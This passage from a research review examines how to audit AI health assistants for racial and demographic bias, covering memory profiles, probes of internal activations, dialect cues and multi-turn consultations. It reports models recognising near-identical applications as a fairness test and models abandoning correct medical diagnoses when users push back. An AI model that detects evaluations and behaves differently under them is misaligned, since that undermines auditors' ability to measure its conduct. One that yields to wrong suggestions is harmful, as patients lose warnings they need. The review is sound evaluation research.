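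The models also described the task as a fairness test 89% of the time when the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so they weren't necessarily reacting to race. Near-identical applications seem to be enough for the models to recognize a test. In both cases the models ranked all four copies equally every time, which is sensible for identical applications but doesn't show how they would treat different ones.

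The answers also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When the models were given a list of possible purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised tasks. But they also chose it for 74% of similar tasks with no demographic contrast, so the option probably prompted the answer. The open question has weaknesses too, because the researchers scored the replies by keywords and did not check the scoring independently.

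Neither question shows whether a model suspected a test while ranking the applicants, or whether that suspicion changed its ranking. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, or may work out the purpose only when asked.

A paired audit of conversations has an advantage here because the model talking to User A never sees User B. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a single application and asked the open question, none called it a fairness test. A conversation could still look artificial for other reasons, such as a patient listing every symptom in textbook order, so the auditor should ask the same open question about a sample of finished transcripts.

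## How a conversation reveals who the user is

In most of the tests described so far, the model learned the patient's group from a label or a name. User A doesn't state his race when he asks about his chest pain, but someone who uses a chatbot for months gives it many other signals. His dialect is in every message, and his account may carry his name. The topics he brings up are also a signal, because they vary with people's age, sex and background, and he may have spent the previous half hour on a job application. He may have mentioned last week that he is Black, and if the service has a memory, notes from earlier conversations may reach the model with his new question.

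### What a service remembers

Stored memory is the cue that users see least. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mental health support, built a test assistant based on published accounts of how leading chatbots manage memory. The assistant's model receives a core profile of the user, then summaries of past sessions, then notes by topic, all marked as background so that the model doesn't treat them as a new message. The health coach in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly extracts facts from earlier conversations, compares them with the facts already stored, and retrieves those that seem relevant to the current question.

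*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT logs and memories, found that the memory feature turned one-off health questions into lasting profile entries. The feature also saved details of users' finances and living conditions. If User A mentioned in the spring that he was behind on his rent, the model may have that fact in its context when he describes his chest pain in the autumn.

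Some of a model's claims about a user may be guesswork. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for personal writing, such as a birthday gift suggestion or a description of the person's apartment. A separate model judged whether the three facts supported each claim. It found no support for 35% to 49% of claims, depending on which model wrote them. Most of the unsupported claims were plain inventions, but about a tenth of all claims relied on stereotypes about the person's job or group. The rate may be much lower in medical advice, because these tasks invited invention by asking for details that three facts can't provide.

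In a pilot, the same researchers had models keep a written profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. It still included "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot had only two invented users, and the researchers told the models to keep earlier entries, so the growth is unsurprising. The uncorrected error is more worrying, because a wrong guess about User A's circumstances could affect his advice long after the conversation that prompted it.

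### Reading the model's guess

An auditor could simply ask the model what race it thinks User A is, but models often describe their own workings badly. Researchers therefore use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age, gender, education and social class on the model Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had two language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait. At the end of each, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last token in each layer. A probe then estimates the probability that the user belongs to a given group:

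p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are weights learned from labeled conversations, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

The probe's accuracy shows that the activations contained information about the user's group, but not that the model had inferred anything about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the text of the same conversations and got almost the same accuracy, for example 92% for gender compared with the probe's 94%. The users' text was therefore enough to identify their group, as expected, because a model told to play a woman tends to write what it associates with women.

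Chen, Wu and colleagues also used probes to change the model's answers by adding a probe's weights to the activations as the model wrote. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers shifted its activations toward "low socioeconomic status", it said that there were no direct flights. The experiment shows that a representation of class can change what this model tells a user, but not how strongly it does so without this intervention.

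### How the guess changes over several turns

The same team tested the probes on 19 people, mostly students and researchers, who asked for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The probes became more accurate as the conversations went on, reaching 78% across age, gender and education after six turns. Accuracy averaged over all turns was 70% for men and 59% for women. One man got suggestions for dresses, apparently because the model had classified him as a woman.

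In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested what drives a model's guesses about who the user is. They used templates to write conversations in which users introduce themselves and then ask about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. Some users stated their demographic group, and some asked about things stereotypically associated with a particular group. The researchers probed three small models after the introduction and after one, three and six rounds.

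Stereotyped topics strongly affected how the probes classified users. When a user had not stated a race but asked about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. Stating one's group reduced the effect but didn't always prevent it. When the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Probes could also become less accurate about stated traits as a conversation went on. Even with neutral topics, the probe for OLMo 2 identified the user's stated age group correctly in only 67% of conversations by the end.

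The models rarely revealed these guesses when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of responses to questions such as "What is my race?" But the guesses could still affect other responses, so an auditor who only asked direct questions would miss this. When a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", for example, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

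Real conversations seem to reveal much less about users than these artificial ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes for two models on real chats whose users had reported their own demographics. The probes generally beat guessing, but not by much. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, to infer users' traits from 7,481 conversations. It did better than always choosing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity, it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always choosing the largest group would have scored 73.2. These conversations averaged only 3.4 turns, so a model with months of stored history may be able to infer more.

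### Why a guess need not change the advice

A model can represent information about a user without acting on it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared models' internal estimates of a user's expertise with the reading level of their answers. It found stronger demographic associations in the internal estimates than in the answers. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) studied whether one can remove a model's bias without removing its ability to recognize demographics. According to *Topics as Proxies*, bias and demographic recognition involve separable mechanisms, although the evidence comes from one family of models and tasks about occupations.

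A model may also respond to a turn of phrase that is common in one dialect without inferring the speaker's race. User A could then get worse advice even though a probe finds no trace of race in the activations. An auditor therefore has to compare the advice itself to find a difference, and can then use probes to help explain it.

### Real chats placed before a medical question

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether the signals in ordinary chats affect advice. The researchers used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various language models that includes each person's self-reported demographics. After each conversation, they added an unrelated question, as if the user had changed the subject. In one, the user has had a headache for two days and asks whether professional standards call for seeing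 a doctor. The model had to answer yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer. Other questions covered law, government benefits, politics and salaries.

Researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Llama 3's answers to just under half of the 102 medical questions differed significantly depending on whether they followed Black or White users' conversations. The symptoms were the same in both cases, and a doctor had checked that the right answers did not depend on demographics.

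That headline result partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. For each symptom, they tried several durations and wordings and kept the version on which the model was most uncertain. Uncertain answers are the easiest to shift. Raising the log-odds of a yes by 0.2 moves a probability of 50% to 55%, but moves 95% only to 96%. The result therefore means that Llama 3 was sensitive on half of a set of unusually borderline questions, not half of all medical questions. The selection is still reasonable, because bias is easiest to see on such questions and real patients do ask about borderline symptoms. The two models also answered partly different questions, which makes them harder to compare.

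The researchers called a question sensitive if its p-value was below 0.05, without correcting for the number of questions. With 102 questions, about five would pass by chance, so ordinary false positives can't explain a count near 50. But the same conversations preceded every question, so if Black participants' chats happened to differ from White participants' chats in a way that made the model more cautious, the answers to dozens of questions would shift together. The count is therefore closer to one finding observed many times than to 50 separate findings. It also doesn't show how large the differences are, because with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

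The groups could differ in the topics of their earlier chats. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the type of conversation (unguided, about values or about something controversial), but not for topic. They also did not separate race from region. The vast majority of PRISM's Black participants are from Africa, so the comparison provides little evidence about Black Americans such as User A.

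Both models were more likely to tell Black users than White users to seek care, which is also not what the studies of human clinicians would suggest. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the advice was consistent, not whether it was correct, so it is unclear whether Black users were sent on needless visits or White users were missing visits they needed. The result for age looks more dangerous, because the models were less likely to send older people to a doctor for the same symptoms.

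### How much the topic matters

*Topics as Proxies* largely repeated this experiment with three newer or smaller models, 50 questions from each of the five fields, and a second collection of 26,521 conversations. It again found statistically significant differences between groups, but they were small. Outside the salary questions, the two most different groups got different answers to fewer than one question in 50 on average, and never to more than about two in 50. The medical and legal questions showed the fewest significant differences.

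Differences between individual conversations were far larger, reaching 50 percentage points in some fields. The topic of the conversation was usually the best predictor of these differences. Models were more likely to recommend medical attention after a chat about pets or an adventurous holiday, and less likely after a request for creative writing or a discussion about relationships, though none of these topics affects whether a headache needs a doctor.

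Groups tend to talk about different topics, so a model's responses can differ between groups even if the model infers nothing about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that people living in Europe and the Americas talked about animals more often than others, which would help explain why models more often told them to see a doctor. Topic explains only part of the difference, since adding it to the statistical model reduced the apparent influence of demographic traits by about 15% on average.

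Whether an auditor should hold the topic fixed depends on the purpose of the audit. To learn whether User A's dialect changes the advice he gets, the auditor has to give User A and User B the same earlier conversation, because otherwise topic is a confounder. But the auditor should leave the topics as they are if the purpose is to learn whether Black and White users get different advice in practice, since a user who gets worse advice because of an earlier chat about job hunting still gets worse advice.

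### Four cues for one group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of signaling a user's race or gender. They expanded a set of questions about health, salaries and law from Kearney and colleagues' collection and tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on a total of 14.8 million prompts. Some prompts included a name or demographic label in a short memory note before the question. Others used real conversations with American users as the earlier chat. For the dialect cue, a model translated the question into African American English, and a native speaker checked the results.

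The study measured how each cue changed the answer to each question compared with no cue, and correlated these changes. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. Within one racial group, the changes caused by different types of cue had an average correlation of only 0.66. The type of cue (a name, a label or an old chat) therefore affected the pattern of the model's answers more than the race it suggested.

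Groups can be treated differently even when the correlation is 0.98. Suppose a White-sounding name changes the chance that a model recommends seeing a doctor on four questions by 10, 0, −6 and 2 percentage points, and a Black-sounding name changes it by 13, 3, −3 and 5. The correlation between the two sets of changes is 1, yet the Black user is three points more likely to get that advice on every question. Detecting that gap requires comparing the average answers, which Tonneau and colleagues also did. The table summarizes the results and shows how often two of the models identified the user as Black when asked to infer race from the same prompts.

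| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 inferred "Black" | GPT-5.2 inferred "Black" | Average Black–White gap in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 99.3% | Often present |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Little or none |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | Often present |
| Earlier chat | Under 2% | Under 2% | Little or none |

The direction of the racial gap often depended on which cue signaled the user's race. In eight of nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue produced a gap that clearly favored Black users, while another produced one that clearly favored White users. On legal questions, for instance, GPT-5.2 looked biased in favor of Black users with some cues and against them with others.

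The models hardly ever inferred from an earlier chat that a user was Black, which may be one reason the earlier chats produced almost no average racial difference. The design also left less room for other explanations, because all the users were American and topics were better balanced than in Kearney and colleagues' experiment. The researchers sampled 50 sets of conversations, each with one from every group, and in one of their two sources the conversations in a set began with the same prompt.

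The two studies also measured different things. Kearney and colleagues' sensitivity score counts a question regardless of whether the difference favors Black or White users, but in an average, differences in opposite directions cancel out. The largest average salary gap Kearney and colleagues found was only a little over $400. The findings of "half of the questions" and "almost no difference" therefore conflict less than they seem to.

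A label had more effect than an earlier chat, probably because it was so obvious. The models usually didn't infer race from dialect, so its effect needs another explanation. OLMo 2 must have been responding to the wording itself, because it never identified a user as Black from dialect yet had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with Black-to-White outcome ratios from 0.92 to 1.08.

That wording effect is hard to interpret because of how the test was designed. In the name comparison, both users have a memory note and only the name differs. For dialect, the researchers compared a rewritten question with the original, so the difference includes any effect of rewriting itself. They didn't use a paraphrase control of the kind Yang and colleagues proposed. Their printed example, "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", also combines dialect grammar with a phrase from a medical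 form, and User A would probably word it differently.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that models were biased both when told that someone spoke a dialect and when the person wrote in it, but the bias was greater when they were told.

### The same person with six cues

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, with more models and fewer conversations. They tested seven models on 1,666 questions and writing tasks, and signaled the user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four of the cues gave a name or stated the user's group, either in the system prompt (the developer's background instructions) or in the user's message. The other two were an earlier chat by a real person and one written by a language model.

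Weeber and colleagues found correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 among the results for different cues, whereas Tonneau and colleagues found 0.66. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, and Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes from an answer given without a cue. Correlating the answers themselves gives a higher figure because answers to easy and hard questions differ a great deal whatever the cue.

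The choice of cue mattered much more when Weeber and colleagues looked for group differences. They tested 24 combinations, each pairing a task with age, gender or race. They found a significant difference in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real person's earlier chat, and in 20 when the user stated their group. Any other cue reproduced exactly the same differences as the real chats in only two of those nine combinations.

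A stated age can be a misleading substitute for the cues in a real conversation. When users stated that they were older, the models recommended medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. That makes some clinical sense, and a user who mentions his age may well want the answer to reflect it. But Kearney and colleagues, using real chats and different models, found the opposite. An audit that used only stated ages could have concluded that models give older people more cautious advice.

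The figure of nine for real chats is less certain than it looks because the researchers used only five conversations per group and didn't control their topics. If two of one group's five chats happened to be about pets, the topic could have produced a difference that has nothing to do with the group.

### When the cue is a stored profile

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested memory with a task where the user's identity should not matter. In the main test, 15 models read short scenes about other people and chose the most likely emotion. In one scene, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the right answer is joy. The researchers removed nine of the 42 scenes, leaving 33, because annotators thought the answers might vary with a person's background.

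The system prompt then included a profile of the user. Each of the 30 profiles had two versions, an advantaged one with money and useful connections and a disadvantaged one with neither.

| Model | Score with no profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
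| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models, including the first three in the table, scored significantly higher with the advantaged profiles. Qwen2.5 7B did the reverse, and the other eight showed no significant difference. The gaps were modest. Each scene is worth about three points, so Claude 3.7's gap of 2.7 points is slightly less than one extra wrong answer per test. Having any profile at all lowered its score much more, by nearly 11 points even for advantaged users, so using irrelevant facts was a bigger problem for this model than unfairness between users.

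These results don't isolate race or class, because the two versions of a profile could differ in many details at once, as with a full professor at Stanford and an adjunct at a regional university. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 81 simpler profiles that combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Some models were less accurate for Muslim, non-binary or older users, while others were more accurate for some of the same groups. When the task was to advise a user who felt anxious or angry, Claude 3.7 chose worse advice for women and non-binary people than for men. The models are now old and the tests weren't medical, but a health assistant with memory could make the same mistake of using a profile when it isn't relevant.

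### Choosing cues for an audit

Each of these cues that User A is Black tests a different situation, so an auditor can't treat them as interchangeable. A label shows how the model responds when a user states his race, and a name shows how it responds when the service passes on the name on his account. If most conversations include neither, a large effect of labels is weak evidence about the advice most users get. A null result for names also doesn't rule out bias against a dialect.

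An auditor should start with the cue that the product's own users reveal. For User A, that is his dialect, written as its speakers type it to a chatbot, with a reworded standard English version as a control. If the product has a memory, the auditor should also test the kind of entry it actually stores, and match both users' profiles on everything except the cue. Earlier chats should either cover the same topic for both users or be numerous enough that no single topic determines the result.

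Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each cue's result separately instead of pooling them. Pooling can hide a serious problem. If dialect lowers the chance of an emergency referral by four points and a label raises it by four, the average effect is zero, but a man who writes like User A and never states his race is still less likely to be referred.

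## What several turns can show that one prompt cannot

The experiments that placed an earlier chat before a question still ended after one reply, so they could not show what happens when the model chooses its own questions, the user disputes its advice, or an early reply affects later ones.

### Questions the model never asks

Suppose that one fact matters a great deal, as the father's heart attack does for User A and User B, and that users mention it only when the model asks. The model asks 80% of the users in group 1 and 60% of those in group 2. It then refers 90% of the users it asked and 40% of those it didn't ask, whatever their group. The referral rates are:

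group 1 = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

group 2 = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

Group 2's referral rate is 10 percentage points lower, although the same referral rule applies to everyone. The gap equals the difference in asking rates (0.2) times the difference the answer makes to the referral rate (0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5).

A complete vignette states the fact for both groups, so the model refers 90% of each group. If the vignette omits the fact and requires an immediate decision, the model refers 40% of each. Neither test would show a difference, and running more cases wouldn't change that.

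An auditor could find the gap by comparing the final advice, but recording the model's questions would take fewer conversations. If the two users' conversations vary independently, 44% of pairs will differ on whether the model asked, and 38% on whether it made a referral. By the earlier rule for an 80% chance of detection, the auditor needs about 90 pairs to detect the 20-point gap in questions, but about 300 to detect the 10-point gap in referrals.

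*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) simulates consultations from patient records. In one case, the model asked the key question for heart failure, about breathlessness when lying down, to a patient who described the symptoms precisely but not to a less educated patient with the same record. The researchers reviewed 943 failed consultations and found that the model had left out decisive questions in 30% of them.

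A test can measure the harm from a missed question only if the user can answer the questions the model does ask. In a fixed-script conversation, researchers write the user's messages in advance and send them regardless of what the model replies. In an adaptive conversation, each user message responds to what the model has just said. A fixed script can show that the model asked User B about his father and didn't ask User A. But the scripted User B can't answer, so the question doesn't affect the advice he gets.

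### Whether more facts weaken a label

A missed question would do further harm if models rely more on a person's group when they have little other information about that person. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with school counseling. Six models played an experienced counselor and answered multiple-choice questions about a student, such as which kind of college to recommend or how much potential the student had. The student had either one of 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male", or no label.

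The researchers wrote the descriptions at nine levels of detail. The barest gave only the label, others added vague praise or criticism, and the fullest gave grades, attendance and disciplinary record. Two levels included conflicting information, such as good grades alongside teachers' complaints about motivation.

On a scale from 1 to 4, the models given only a label rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of unlabeled students, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. Across all labels, the average absolute difference from an unlabeled student was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures.

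This is fairly good evidence that facts reduce a label's effect, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Both figures are averages that ignore the direction of differences, so chance differences don't cancel out and some of each figure is noise. Concrete numbers may also make the right answer so obvious that there is little room for bias, since almost any counselor would recommend a good university to a student with top grades.

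There were exceptions. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labeled students 0.29 points higher on average when the description gave middling grades and attendance. Added facts also reversed the bias in whether models attributed a student's difficulties to lack of effort or to outside circumstances. The models blamed immigrant students 0.25 points more than unlabeled ones after vague praise, but were 0.30 points more sympathetic to immigrant students when the description gave middling grades and attendance instead.

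Adamczyk and colleagues supplied the facts themselves in one prompt. In a conversation, User A gives many of them only when the model asks. If the model asks him fewer questions than it asks the other man, it may miss the fact that makes his case urgent and also have more reason to rely on a guess about his group. If it questions both men thoroughly, the conversation could end with less bias than a short single prompt would show. Single-prompt results can therefore overstate or understate the bias in conversations.

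### When the user objects

Two users can also get the same good advice at first and lose it at different rates. Suppose that each time a user says it is probably heartburn, the model keeps its warning 95% of the time with User B and 85% with User A. After one objection, the gap is 10 points. After three, if each objection has the same effect, the model still gives the warning in 86% of User B's conversations (0.95³) and 61% of User A's (0.85³), a gap of about 24 points.

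Such a gap can arise only if models sometimes give in to wrong suggestions. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 17 models do so on three sets of medical questions. Each model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, it was offered another wrong answer in each later turn and asked whether to stick or switch. A model passed only if it kept the correct answer to the end.

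In a second experiment, the model could choose only between a wrong diagnosis and "none of the above". If it rejected the diagnosis, the researchers suggested another, which was sometimes right. The table shows results for five of the models on difficult real cases published in the JAMA medical journals.

| Model | Correct with all options at once | Correct to the end with options one at a time | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Accepted the right suggestion |
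|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.3% | 60.2% | 46.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

Qwen3's sharp drop in score probably has little to do with medicine. Tossing a coin in each of three turns would keep the correct answer 12.5% of the time, and three Qwen3 models of very different sizes all scored 12.8% or 12.9% on these cases. The three models also accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often. They may have mishandled the answer format. On the MedQA exam questions, the average loss was 16.4 points across all 17 models, but 7.6 without those three.

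GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, hardly ever gave up a correct diagnosis, so on such questions it had little room to yield more to one group than another. It was much less firm when none of the options was right, and still answered "none of the above" in only 49% of the JAMA cases after hearing every wrong suggestion. Unequal yielding may therefore be easier to find when the model has reason to be unsure, as it often does with a patient it can't examine.

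Guo and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did so for voice assistants, using non-medical questions. The researchers generated spoken requests for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the speaker suited a job, keeping the words the same while changing the synthetic voice's age, sex or accent. They then took the requests that had received a "no" in every voice, disputed that answer for up to four more turns, and counted how often the model reversed it.

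| Model | Young man's voice | Young woman's voice | Older man's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71% | 69% | 88% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 91% | 84% | 95% |

Both models gave way most often to the older man and least often to the young woman. A test of the first answers alone would have found no difference in these cases. But the researchers don't report a margin of error or the number of cases behind each percentage. With 100 cases per voice, the 17-point gap between the older and younger man would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, but with 30 it would be less than two. The 2-point gap between the young man and young woman on Qwen2.5-Omni means little at either sample size. The researchers also report no figures for older women, so readers can't separate the effect of age from that of sex.

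Even if the differences are real, there is another explanation for them. The model can give two users the same refusal with different degrees of confidence. Similarly, changing a biography from male to female shifted Qwen3-32B's odds but usually didn't change its answer. If the model was 55% sure of its "no" to the older man and 90% sure of its "no" to the young woman, it would take less persuasion from him to change its answer. The bias would then have been present in the first turn, and the later turns would only have made it visible. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities could check this before concluding that objections themselves have unequal effects.

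A model that gave way helped the job applicants, but with User A it would be withdrawing a warning he needed. It is also hard to predict which of the two men would be worse off. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* found that some models defer more to a sophisticated tone than to stated expertise. If such models treat standard English as more authoritative, User B may find it easier to talk them out of the warning, so an auditor should test for a difference in both directions.

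The model's role and its knowledge of the user may also matter. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* found that models given detailed personal profiles abandoned their positions more often when acting as a social peer, but challenged users more when acting as an adviser. Demographic information alone did not explain these effects. An audit of a medical assistant should therefore use the assistant's real instructions, since a model told to be a friendly companion may respond differently to the same objection.

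### Early replies that shape later ones

If the model suggests heartburn to User A in the second turn, it may spend the next three turns asking about meals and antacids. The first suggestion affects which facts the model learns and what User A thinks is worth mentioning. Philippe Laban and colleagues reported in 2025 that when users reveal a task bit by bit, models often make assumptions too soon, and the errors compound over later turns. A small difference between demographic groups in the model's first guess could grow in the same way.

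Research on stereotypes gives some idea of how much earlier text affects later replies. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models in about 10,000 five-turn conversations, most of them fixed scripts, and scored only the last reply. In one task, the user had the model rewrite or paraphrase biased statements, then asked a question that invited a biased answer. On stereotypes, the six models gave biased answers between 13% and 58% of the time. The models are old, and the bias came from the user's messages, so this doesn't show that a model's own early mistake would persist.

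*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used adaptive conversations instead. It drew 240 stereotypes from FairMT-Bench, 40 each about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o-mini played the user. Given a stereotype and the other model's latest reply, it had to write a question that might bring out bias without stating the stereotype outright. Six small or inexpensive models answered, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was biased.

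Models often gave one biased reply and then an unbiased one, and long runs of biased replies were rare. The replies did not become steadily more biased as the conversations went on. In 5% to 10% of conversations, depending on the model, bias disappeared and later came back. A test that scored only the final turn would miss many of the biased replies.

The adaptive conversations were also more coherent than the scripted ones, averaging between 4.6 and 5.0 on a five-point scale across models, compared with 3.0 to 3.5. A scripted user may keep disputing a refusal that the model never made. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Olmo 3 7B gave more biased answers than Gemma 3 12B on the scripts, but fewer in the adaptive conversations. Hida and colleagues point out that the methods differ in more than whether the user adapts, so the changed ranking may have other causes.

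### Why a longer conversation contains more biased replies

A per-turn rate is the share of replies at a given turn that are biased, and a cumulative rate is the share of conversations with at least one biased reply so far. The cumulative rate can never fall, and it rises even when nothing about the model's behavior changes. If every reply has a 4% chance of being biased, the cumulative rate after five turns is:

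1 − 0.96⁵ = 0.18

Hida and colleagues found that the cumulative rate of biased replies over five turns was higher than the rate when they asked a model about the stereotype directly in a single prompt. They concluded that single-turn tests can underestimate bias. That is true if the aim is to predict whether a user will see any biased reply, but the higher rate doesn't show that conversation makes a model more biased. The table compares the observed results with what would happen if a model had five independent chances to give a biased reply, each at its single-prompt rate.

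| Model | One direct question | Expected over five turns at that rate | Observed over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3% | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.9% | 49.9% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4 | 4.2% | 19.2% | 12.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2% | 19.2% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.7% | 8.1% | 17.5% |

Four of the six models did no worse than repetition alone would predict, and one of them, Qwen3, did far better. Gemma and Gemini did worse. Gemini's single-prompt rate rests on 4 biased replies out of 240, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, and repetition at that rate would account for its whole five-turn figure. The questions also differed, because the single prompt asked about the stereotype directly and the conversations approached it indirectly. A better comparison would be to take the user's fifth message, reword it to make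 sense alone, and send it to the same model in a new chat.

The researchers also extended the conversations to ten turns. Depending on the model, between 7.9% and 11.3% of conversations had their first biased reply in turns 6 to 10, so an audit that stopped after five turns would have missed the bias in them. The extra turns raised the share of conversations with a biased reply most for stereotypes about religion, by 13.3 percentage points on average, and least for those about age, by 5.0.

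These late cases don't show that the risk rises with time. A constant 4% chance of bias per turn would have added 15 percentage points in turns 6 to 10, more than any model's overall increase. The smaller increase also doesn't show that the models became more careful. Suppose half the topics carry an 8% chance of bias in every turn and the other half carry none. The average chance per turn is still 4%, but turns 6 to 10 add only 11 points, because many conversations on the risky topics already had a biased reply by the fifth turn.

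The judge's mistakes also accumulate over several turns. If it wrongly flagged 2% of unbiased replies, almost 10% of unbiased five-turn conversations would count as biased. Three of the researchers labeled 125 replies, and their majority label matched GPT-4o-mini's on 79%. That is fair agreement on a subjective question, but the judge could still make enough errors to matter when the true rate of bias is only a few percent.

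The judge's definition of bias also limits what the study can show about advice. The judge counted a reply as biased if it supported the stereotype, even indirectly. In one conversation, the user asked whether it was a valid concern that children are more trouble than they're worth. The model said it was, citing money and stress, and the judge counted this as bias. Whether or not that label was right, the study never compared two users. A model could agree with a stereotype about Black people and still give User A the same advice as User B. It could also reject every stereotype but fail to ask about his father.

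### The same cases with and without a conversation

To find out whether conversation itself adds to a bias, researchers need to run the same cases both as single prompts and as conversations. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this. It tested four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. The model either read the complete vignette or had to question an AI agent that played the patient. The researchers changed or removed the patient's gender, or made changes with no medical meaning, such as typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters.

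| Change to the case | Loss of accuracy, complete vignette | Loss of accuracy, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.7 points | 7.4 points |
| Gender removed | 8.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Exclamation marks added | 5.2 points | 7.6 points |
| Extra spaces added | 8.7 points | 9.1 points |
| Average of all seven changes | 7.5 points | 7.6 points |

The researchers write that conversation amplified the problem, but the two averages are almost the same. The only sizable increase was for exclamation marks, and the margins of error for those two figures overlap. Changing the patient's gender did no more damage than adding spaces, so the loss is weak evidence about gender in particular. Oddly, these very different changes caused similar losses, which may share a cause unrelated to the content of the changes, such as a difference in how the researchers processed the original and edited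 cases.

When a model was more accurate for one sex on the unedited cases, the gap tended to remain in conversations about the edited cases, although swapping or removing gender reduced it. In another part of the study, which used patients' written questions and single replies, adding spaces produced about 7% more errors for women than for men. Messy typing could reveal a difference that would not appear in clean test cases, so an auditor should include some messages with real users' spacing and spelling.

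The researchers scored the conversations only on whether the final diagnosis was right. If a model asked women fewer questions but still learned enough to name the disease, its score would not have changed. The study therefore provides little evidence about unequal questioning, even though its models had to ask questions.

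## Full consultations with simulated patients

The AI agent that answered questions in Gourabathina and colleagues' conversations was a simulated patient, a language model instructed to play a patient from a fixed sheet of facts. Unlike a fixed script, a simulated patient can answer whatever the model being tested asks, so researchers can trace how a question it fails to ask affects its final advice. A simulated patient is also far cheaper than an actor. Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, report that their system, CRAFT-MD, can run 10,000 consultations in two to three days. They estimate that people would need about 500 hours just to play the patients. The drawback is that the simulated patient is also a language model and may have its own biases.

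### Building the patient

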